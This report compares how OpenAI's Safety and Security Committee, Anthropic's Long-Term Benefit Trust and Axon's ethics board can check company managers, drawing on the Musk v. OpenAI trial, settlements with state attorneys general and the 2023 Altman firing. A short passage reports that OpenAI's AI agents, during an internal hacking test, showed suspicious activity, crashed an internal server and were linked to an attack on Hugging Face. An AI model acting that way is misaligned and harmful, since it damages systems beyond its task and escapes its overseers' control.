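Press accounts of these events are contradictory. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* reports that Altman gave the directors incorrect information during the GPT-4 Turbo launch. In Hagey's account and Murati's testimony, he gave the incorrect information about Turbo to Murati and misdescribed the GPT-4 features to the directors. Windows Central describes the India test and then reports that OpenAI's lead counsel, Kwon, refuted the allegations, which makes it sound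 as though he denied that the test took place, when his denial was about Turbo.

The trial coverage has similar mistakes. Khaleej Times reports that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos" and quotes her complaint that he told different people opposite things. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* identifies Musk as the person creating chaos. The fuller quotation in Khaleej Times makes it more likely that she meant Altman.

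These mistakes change who looks responsible. Merging the three incidents makes it look as if Altman lied to his directors so that an unreviewed model could be released, but the evidence doesn't support that for any of them. Microsoft did launch an unreviewed model in India, and the complaint against Altman is that he kept quiet or let it happen.

### What Altman answered, and what the trial could decide

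When Altman testified on May 12, 2026, Musk's lawyers confronted him with the testimony of Murati, Toner and Sutskever, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He said he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, and added, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This general denial doesn't explain what Kwon told him about Turbo or why he thought the joint board had approved three features.

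OpenAI responded in similarly broad terms, arguing that Musk was mainly trying to hurt a competitor. Bret Taylor, who chairs its nonprofit, testified that the mission was "still front-and-center", according to California Insider. Musk's motives are a good reason to read his lawyers' claims sceptically, but they don't affect whether Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India.

In the lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the charitable mission he had helped to fund. He wanted $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, the reversal of its conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The safety reviews came up only as evidence about whether OpenAI had neglected its mission and whether Altman told the truth. Before the trial, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that "part of this is about whether a jury believes the people who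 will testify", according to an earlier Verge column, also on TechYes.

A verdict on Musk's claims doesn't settle what happened at the joint board. Jurors could believe all of Murati's testimony and still side with OpenAI, since a chief executive can mislead a colleague about one review without having betrayed a charity. They could also side with Musk because of how OpenAI restructured itself, without considering GPT-4 Turbo. His claims didn't require them to decide whether a trial with real users in India counted as a deployment, which the joint board's rules didn't specify.

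## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to halt a release

OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee reviews the company's models, but it is unclear whether the joint board still does. OpenAI has strengthened the committee in stages. In 2023, managers decided on releases and the directors could reverse their decisions. By late 2025, OpenAI had promised two state attorneys general that a committee of directors could halt a model's release.

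### How the committee got its power

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made the chief executive, or a person he designated, "the default decision-maker on all decisions". The company published it in December 2023, a month after its directors fired Altman and lost the dispute that followed. The Safety Advisory Group would study the evidence and recommend what to do, but managers appointed its members and chair. OpenAI said the group could not "filibuster", since managers could make decisions without it.

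The directors could "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". OpenAI also promised to send them a monthly report and other documents without waiting for them to ask. This was a sensible response to the kind of problem Toner later described, in which directors knew only what Altman chose to tell them.

Still, reversing a decision is harder than withholding approval. By the time the directors act, managers have already decided and perhaps told customers, so the directors must confront them to change anything. In both of OpenAI's worked examples, managers accept the safety staff's advice and the board doesn't overrule them.

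In May 2024 OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards and report to the full board. Chief executive Sam Altman led it with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five OpenAI employees joined them, according to SD Times' *OpenAI forms new Safety and Security Committee*. Altman and people who worked for him held six of the nine seats, so the committee could hardly have acted as a check on him.

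After those 90 days, OpenAI rebuilt the committee as an independent body of directors. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members: Kolter, the chair; D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Managers would brief them on the safety tests for major releases. The committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". The wording does not make clear whether the four members could delay a release by themselves or needed the rest of the board, which included Altman.

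### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General on October 27, 2025, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to demand safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI presented halting a release as a power the committee already had, although its announcement a year earlier had mentioned only delay.

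The part about thresholds matters because OpenAI's own rules cover only enormous harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that makes some teenage users more depressed would fall far short of that. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in 2025, partly because it didn't meet this definition. On a plain reading of the memorandum, the committee could still halt a model over either risk.

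The committee now belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, rather than to the company that sells the models. The two had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" (the legal term for the restructuring). Outsiders don't know what that practice was, and the board resolution of September 15, 2024 that set out the committee's authority isn't public. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release it.

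OpenAI also accepted a rule that, on safety and security issues, its directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The rule expressly covers everything the committee's members do in that role. A member who voted to release a model because a delay would cost investors money would therefore break the rule. That motive would be difficult to prove, since the member could always say that he thought the model was safe.

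Kolter has unusually good access to information. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything regularly shared with the company's directors, plus anything else they get about AI safety. This access would have helped the directors who learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, but it doesn't entitle him to documents that managers also withhold from the company's directors.

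The memorandum has no end date. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. OpenAI promised "advance notice" of a material change to the committee's authority, but set no minimum number of days.

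The wording is also somewhat inconsistent. If the committee "will continue to have" its power, OpenAI shouldn't be able to take it away. But OpenAI's promise to give notice of material changes suggests it can make them. In a dispute, the attorney general would presumably rely on the first phrase and OpenAI on the second, and a judge in San Francisco would have to choose between them.

OpenAI faces no set fine or automatic penalty for breaking its promises. The attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", so he could presumably ask the court to enforce those promises. His agreement not to object to the restructuring also depended on OpenAI having told him everything relevant, and if it hadn't, he might try to reopen the deal. But investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and a state official seems unlikely to try to undo the restructuring of a company that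 size because its committee had lost some authority.

OpenAI made similar promises in Delaware, where it is incorporated. The state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the committee would have the power to stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). She also gets advance notice of significant governance changes (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). So OpenAI would have to answer to two attorneys general if it weakened the committee, and at least one of them might object.

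### How a model gets from testing to release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Under the 2025 framework, staff begin with automated tests. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed a capability threshold.

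The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. For hacking, a model counts as "High" if, for example, it could carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without human help. A "Critical" model could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a closer look, which might involve outside experts trying to misuse the model.

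If the group rates the model High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, what OpenAI will do about each, and how well those measures work. OpenAI might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what customers do with it, or sell it only to trusted customers. The group then recommends release, requests more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests better ones. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

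Everything up to this point is advice. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and can reject what the group recommends.

At the end of the process, managers brief the committee on the test results. Its members can accept what they hear, ask for more data, demand further safeguards or halt the release. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI hadn't updated its framework since the restructuring, so the document still didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release, which the attorneys general had secured.

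### Where silence means release

A model can get through this process without the committee hearing about it. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. If the model scores low enough on the automated tests, the group can recommend doing nothing more. A smaller model derived from one that was below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safeguards. OpenAI promised to brief the committee on "major" releases but did not define "major". These rules are reasonable because part-time directors can't review every update, but together they let employees and managers decide most of what the committee sees.

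If the committee is briefed and does nothing, the managers' decision stands, as it did in OpenAI's examples from 2023. In OpenAI's summary of the process, managers "can approve or reject these recommendations" and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". The summary does not make the committee's agreement a condition of release.

Some evidence counts against this reading. Taken at face value, an "effective approval right" means that a release can't go ahead unless the committee agrees. Kolter also testified that the members' requests for data can hold up a launch, which suggests that managers wait for the committee to finish.

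The most likely explanation is that OpenAI normally waits for the committee, but that it is unclear whether it has to. A requirement to wait would matter most when a competitor has just released something better and managers are in a hurry. If a release needs the committee's approval, managers must wait until its members have met and agreed. If it only needs them not to object, the members must spot the problem, persuade one another and act before launch day, a deadline they are much more likely to miss than managers are to miss their own.

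### Who sits on the committee now

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were still directors of the nonprofit early that month. The committee has five members if those four remain on it and nobody else has joined.

| Member | Also a director of the company? |
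|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | No |
| Paul Christiano | No, but he attends as a non-voting observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes |

Christiano's appointment is the best reason to think the committee might use its veto. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Few companies would give a seat to someone who writes this about them when joining. He also wrote that the other members of the committee took these issues seriously, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

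But he has only one vote. If the committee decides by majority, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed, the three members who are also company directors could outvote the two who aren't. D'Angelo has a further conflict. According to Not For Private Gain, Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer, so delaying a new model could hurt his own business. None of this shows that any member would vote the wrong way. OpenAI requires people who sit on both boards to take annual training in where their loyalties lie, although one of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer.

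Christiano also helps OpenAI keep its promise that, within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit would have a second director, besides Kolter, who didn't sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain complained in its September report that OpenAI hadn't named anyone. Christiano seems to qualify, because Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is only an observer at the company. California's wording calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit), which could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. But the requirement was presumably meant to add another person with no seat at the company, so the attorney general is unlikely to object.

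The members' lack of staff is a bigger problem than their divided loyalties. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it has announced work mostly on grants and general operations. When Musk's lawyers asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", though its committee can halt a release. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also stressed the late hiring in closing arguments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

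The nonprofit could fix this. Under the memorandum, the company must give it free access to the employees, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So the committee could ask for a few engineers to check the company's test results, and the company would have no obvious grounds for refusing. But nine of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people settling such a dispute would represent both sides.

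### What the committee is known to have done

The two formal requests for delay that Kolter described in court on May 12, 2026 are still the best evidence that the committee does anything. It isn't publicly known how long those delays lasted or whether OpenAI changed the models. Both requests came before his testimony, so they are separate from the delays to Astra that summer.

Kolter said that the committee had "requested" the delays, more than six months after OpenAI agreed in writing that the committee could require them. This may just be politeness, since a chair who expects managers to agree has no reason to give them an order. But his testimony doesn't show that the committee could have insisted, so Not For Private Gain, usually a harsh critic of OpenAI, seems too generous when it cites the testimony to mark the company as compliant with its promise about halting releases.

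In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this. According to Fortune (2026), the group believes OpenAI was responsible for clearing up any ambiguity in the rules before launching the model. The committee could easily have settled this dispute in advance, because it can demand safeguards whether or not the framework requires them. It isn't publicly known whether the committee considered the question.

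The committee's power to halt a release was no use in the events that led to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, because nobody was about to release the models involved. On June 27 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the company's AI agents to a hacking test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so its members could have objected to the tests, but only if somebody had told them about them.

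OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee its investigation into the attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research and internal use as well as public release. That is the right approach, since a model can evidently do damage before anyone decides whether to release it, but it also gives the committee's few part-time directors much more to oversee.

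Ellen Aprill complains that outsiders can hardly tell how well a company is governed, and her complaint applies to all of this. Christiano thinks the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard the committee has almost no record, although he has only just arrived and may be able to change that.

### How strong the veto is

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee probably has the strongest safety veto at any major AI developer. It is explicitly allowed to halt a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own tests. By contrast, Microsoft's executives have the final say on its own models, Anthropic's trustees can act only through the directors they choose, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI explicitly described their joint board as able to refuse a release. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (Route Fifty, 2025)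 quotes Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, as saying that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

In October 2025, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since nobody could point to a time when it had made the company follow its values. This was before Kolter testified, and the two delays are at least some evidence that the committee can influence the company. But the company did not push back on the delays, so they hardly show the nonprofit imposing something on it, which is the evidence Weissman was asking for.

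The agreements with California and Delaware also mean the veto is no longer purely voluntary. Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, a developer that breaks its published safety framework also faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is trivial for a company that raised $122 billion in March 2026, though the bad publicity might matter.

The law also lets OpenAI write the rules it must follow. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain considers weaker than the Preparedness Framework. For example, it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold. OpenAI (2026) replies, in effect, that the Preparedness Framework still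 applies and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. That may be true, but OpenAI can drop those extra practices much more easily than the committee's veto.

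## Who appoints the overseers and who can remove them

OpenAI would struggle to abolish its committee's veto, but a company can weaken a safety board without changing its written powers. Suppose five people can halt a release by majority vote, and three of them want to. A chief executive who can replace members needs to replace only one of the three. The threat may be enough, because members who know they can be replaced will consider the risk of losing their seats before they vote.

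Money can also make overseers less independent. A member who owns shares in the company could lose money when an important release is delayed, and one who relies on a fee may not want to annoy whoever pays it. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) argues that overseers should control their own membership and have funding that a company can't take back after a decision it dislikes. Yoshino and Lemos sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they are partly recommending their own model, but their argument seems right.

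Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the company's directors, is the most elaborate attempt to give overseers this kind of independence.

### How the trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may sacrifice some profit for safety, but the law gives them little incentive to do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company created the trust for this reason.

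Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could at first choose one of the company's five directors, rising to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Its power comes from Class T stock, which carries no right to profits and generally no vote on anything else. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. People with no financial stake in the company lose no money when a release is delayed, so they should find it easier to object.

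The trust is supposed to have five trustees. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees elect their own successors, though the founders helped choose the first group. Frazier, the law professor, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement might help preserve the company's mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, now sits on OpenAI's committee, which suggests that AI companies trust few people with this job.

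Yoshino and Lemos object that trustees serve terms of only one year. If management decided on renewals, it could remove a troublesome trustee within a year. The risk is much smaller under the 2023 rules, which leave the decision to the other trustees. But Yoshino and Lemos also point out that the trust's governing agreement isn't public, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how much influence Anthropic has over renewals.

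### What the founders control

The shares Anthropic sold to the public in November 2026 carry one vote each (Anthropic, 2026), but ordinary investors can't outvote the founders. Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Those matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

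Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use this share, so any four can usually decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't agree, Founder LLC generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who would put revenue ahead of safety. Amazon owns nearly 11% of the company and Google's parent, Alphabet, owns nearly 10%, but both will hold non-voting stock. It does not protect safety decisions from the founders, who include the managers a safety board is supposed to check. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board.

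The founders also have large financial stakes in the company. Each Amodei owns about 1.3% of it, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) put each sibling's wealth at $19.8 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That would still leave the Amodeis with about $4 billion each, and the founders also have a reason to want the equity they pledged to grow in value.

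Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including the one requiring an independent committee to nominate directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trust was meant to keep the board independent of management, but its power has made it easier for an executive to help choose directors. The trust still elects four of the directors itself, so her influence probably matters most for the other three.

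### How the trust could lose its power

Stokel-Walker found that changing the arrangement would take substantial agreement among several parties. The trustees may not have to be among them, since the 2023 rules let a large enough majority of shareholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent. In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos complained that shareholders still had "little-understood powers to override trust decisions". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the new prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

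Employees vote through Class E, another special class of stock, which carries votes only on certain matters. As thezvi explains, their voting power depends almost entirely on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This is clever because it gives the most influence to people who have promised to give their money away.

Founders and employees are the people most likely to be angry if directors appointed by the trustees block a product, because they built it, they probably believe it is safe, and most of them own shares. If thezvi is right, the trustees' power ultimately depends on management and staff not uniting against them, and a fight over a valuable release might well unite them.

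The trust should become stronger once the founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, then 450 days later Anthropic takes back Founder LLC's special share without payment. The employees' special shares also expire. The trust would keep its right to elect most of the board, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. Directors would also switch to three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, so dissatisfied shareholders would need longer to replace the directors they elect.

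Thezvi expects the founders' control to last until well after the time when Anthropic itself anticipates the singularity, when AI would start to advance faster than people can follow. If so, the trustees would be strongest only after the most dangerous releases, which may be too late to matter.

### From choosing directors to stopping a model

If the trustees learned on Monday that Anthropic would release a dangerous model on Friday, they couldn't order anyone to stop. They also couldn't dismiss Dario Amodei, because the prospectus gives them power only over board seats, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could ask their four directors to object, and those four could presumably outvote the other three and tell Amodei to wait. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to remove them, find willing replacements, and get the new board to meet before Friday.

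The trustees might also hear about the release too late. In 2023 Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave them a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business or its organisation. This right might not apply if managers approve a model themselves, because the board wouldn't have acted.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling severe risks, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on their own whether to approve a model. They had to share their decision with the directors and the trustees before a release, but they didn't have to wait for the trustees to agree.

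Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, so the older wording is not a reliable guide to who decides now. The prospectus is also unclear on this. Frazier was talking about this kind of decision when he said he hadn't seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board. Without such a mandate, the directors may still be able to intervene, but managers don't have to ask them first.

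Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan runs a business that can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, which is decent preparation for deciding whether to delay an AI release. But the Reuters report on the filing in The Standard doesn't mention any power for the committee to halt a release.

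Thezvi describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems fair. Trustees who choose sensible directors can improve a company over several years. Amodei also knows that most of the board doesn't owe its seats to him, which few founders of large technology companies have to worry about. This might make him more careful about which models he approves, but choosing directors is still a very indirect way to stop a release.

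Anthropic also warns investors that its public mission might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that nobody told them. The warning protects cautious managers, but it doesn't help anyone restrain managers who aren't cautious.

### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive themselves, a power Anthropic's trustees lack. They also had no legal duty to increase shareholders' profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. On November 17, 2023, they fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

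Altman's firing threatened OpenAI, which investors valued at more than $80 billion. Many employees owned shares, and the company had been arranging for them to sell some. The firing put that sale in doubt. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and venture capital firms pressed for Altman's return.

Microsoft also offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman three days earlier.

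OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return. Stokel-Walker puts this four days after the firing and TIME puts it five days after, presumably because it was already Wednesday on the East Coast.

By the usual count, four directors fired Altman and three of them (Toner, McCauley and Sutskever) left the board, though TIME reports that three fired him and two resigned. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and is now on the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is supposed to stand up to Altman, and D'Angelo has already seen his allies lose their seats after trying to do so.

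The directors lost, even though nobody disputed their legal right to fire Altman, because they couldn't make the staff stay. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, and they could all move to Microsoft, which already had the computers they needed. If the directors had held out, they might have kept full authority over a company with almost no employees.

The directors weren't trying to stop a release, so this doesn't prove that no board can stop one that employees and investors want. An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale blamed a breakdown in trust instead, but OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't fully check that finding. Trust and safety were also not entirely separate issues, since Toner complained that Altman had misinformed the directors about safety procedures. Still, the episode was not an override or a failed attempt at one, because there was no particular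 model that the directors wanted to hold back and Altman wanted to sell.

A release veto might be easier to defend than the dismissal of a chief executive. If a committee delays a model by six weeks, the employees keep their boss, their jobs and most of the value of their shares. The committee can also show them the test results that worried it. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, they explained their decision so vaguely that employees had little to weigh against his popularity and their own financial interests.

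A long delay would be harder to defend. If OpenAI's committee blocked the company's best model for a year while competitors released theirs, employees might fear for the company's future, as they did in 2023, and could again threaten to leave. The committee would then need support among the staff, which its part-time members would probably find harder to win than a chief executive would.

### Whether it could happen at Anthropic

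When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it couldn't. His answer was easier to believe then, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not yet choose most of the directors. The trust now has that power, and a majority of the board could presumably dismiss Dario Amodei, though four directors would have to agree.

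If they did, they would face employees with even more at stake than OpenAI's had. Hill, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, estimated that at the offering price about 5,100 people, or 96% of Anthropic's staff, held shares worth more than $1 million, and about 600 held more than $100 million. The estimates appear in TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026), a Turkish report that draws on CNN.

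Employees' wealth could help a safety board, since a rich employee can afford to support a costly delay or resign in protest. But Anthropic let employees sell only up to a tenth of their shares when trading began, so most of their money still depended on the share price. A public fight between the directors and the chief executive would presumably hurt that price within minutes. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to quit to get their way, while Anthropic's employees and founders could also vote, if thezvi has read the prospectus correctly.

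### How the three bodies compare

The table compares Anthropic's trust with OpenAI's committee and the board that OpenAI shares, or used to share, with Microsoft. "Unknown" means there is no reliable public account.

| | Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Deployment Safety Board (Microsoft and OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Presumably the board of OpenAI's nonprofit | The existing trustees, under the 2023 rules; the founders helped choose the first group | Unknown |
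| Who removes them | Presumably the same board | Unknown; terms last one year | Unknown |
| Who pays them | Unknown | Presumably Anthropic | Unknown |
| Financial stake | The nonprofit owns 26% of the company, and D'Angelo's business is a major customer; members' own shareholdings unknown | None, if the trustees are "financially disinterested", as Anthropic describes them | Both companies earn money from releases; members' own stakes unknown |
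| Access to staff and documents | Managers brief the members, and the chair receives what the company's directors receive; no known staff of its own | Advance notice of some board decisions, under the 2023 terms; staff unknown | Risk documents that the companies' staff prepare; anything further unknown |

Of the three groups, the trustees have the fewest financial conflicts of interest but also the least direct power over a release. OpenAI's committee has much more power, but it belongs to a nonprofit whose stake would be worth about $220 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The nonprofit can appoint and remove every director of the company, but its control may be weaker than this suggests because many of the same people sit on both boards.

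Members of the joint board may be in the weakest position. If they are ordinary employees of Microsoft and OpenAI, as seems likely, their managers can promote, reassign or fire them, and a member who blocked a launch would have to go back to working for the people who had wanted it.

OpenAI's committee members have better protection than that, but perhaps not much better. If the nonprofit's board decides who serves on the committee, the nine directors who also sit on the company's board could presumably replace Zico Kolter as the committee's chair. Replacing him with someone more agreeable would not change the committee's authority, so OpenAI might not have to notify California. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to notice of significant governance changes, and she could argue that a new chair is one.

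## Corporate ethics committees that turned business down

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust have elaborate legal documents behind them, but neither has a documented override. A few older ethics committees turned business down with hardly any legal protection. Their decisions concerned police cameras, credit scoring and voice imitation rather than large language models, and all predate ChatGPT. These decisions are the closest to an override on the public record, so this section applies the four-part test to each.

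### Face recognition on police cameras

Axon makes the Taser and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. By 2018 cameras were getting cheaper, and Axon was looking to software subscriptions for growth. Michigan Public (2018) reported that real-time face recognition could help sell those subscriptions.

Axon set up an outside ethics board in April 2018. It picked the first members and offered each $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (Segarra, 2018) described a backlash involving more than 40 groups before the members had met. The board's job was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (Axon AI Ethics Board, 2019). Members sent detailed questions to Axon's engineers and received detailed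 answers.

After about a year, the members concluded that face recognition made too many mistakes under real conditions, such as a moving camera in poor light. It also performed worse on women, young people and people of colour. A wrong match against a list of wanted criminals could lead an officer into a confrontation with an innocent person. The members asked Axon to commit not to develop any face-matching products, whether for its cameras or its evidence-storage software.

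Axon agreed on June 27, 2019, the day the report came out. The Policing Project, a New York University centre that helped run the board, announced in *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) that Axon would keep the technology off its products. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, promised less. He said Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", as quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. He continued the research and later changed his mind, both of which his wording allowed.

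This was good advice, and Axon deserves some credit for taking it, but it is a weak example of a board overriding a company. Axon was only considering the idea and had no product ready to sell. Smith mentioned technical limits as well as ethical ones, and the board had found that a camera's battery couldn't power continuous face scanning for a whole shift. Smith also made the final decision.

Lawmakers were also moving to restrict face recognition. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using it a month earlier, and California's legislature was considering a ban on its use in police body cameras. That ban took effect in January 2020 and lasted three years. Police in the most populous state would therefore soon have been unable to use the product Axon gave up.

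A less famous success of the board may be better evidence. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members later credited their influence with getting Axon to withdraw a new software tool that collected data from social media sites. Somebody at Axon presumably wanted to sell the tool, but it isn't publicly known how much money the company expected to make from it or how hard anyone fought for it.

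### The vote against the Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about an idea for a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often resort to guns, which work from further away. A drone could carry the Taser closer while the officer stayed back. American police were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year, and every board member thought the possible benefit was serious (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, *Axon's Project ION*, 2023).

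The members spent over a year on the proposal. They considered only the most sympathetic use, in which the drone replaces a police gun, and designed a small trial with a long list of safeguards. A supervisor would have to approve each shot, elected lawmakers would have to authorise the programme, and Axon could disable the drones of any police force that misused them. In May 2022 the members voted eight to four against running the trial, even if Axon adopted every safeguard.

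The four members in the minority thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given how many lives were at stake. The majority didn't trust police forces to follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 forces, and many officers fired from one for misconduct find work at another. A trial in a well-run force wouldn't show what would happen once Axon sold the drones to the others.

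Less than three weeks later Axon announced that it had "formally begun development" of a Taser drone anyway. A gunman had just murdered 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon presented the drone as a way to disable school shooters in under 60 seconds. The board had never evaluated this use. Axon told the members shortly before the announcement, and they pleaded with the company to pull back. Smith said in an interview that he was going ahead because he thought the drone could save lives, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

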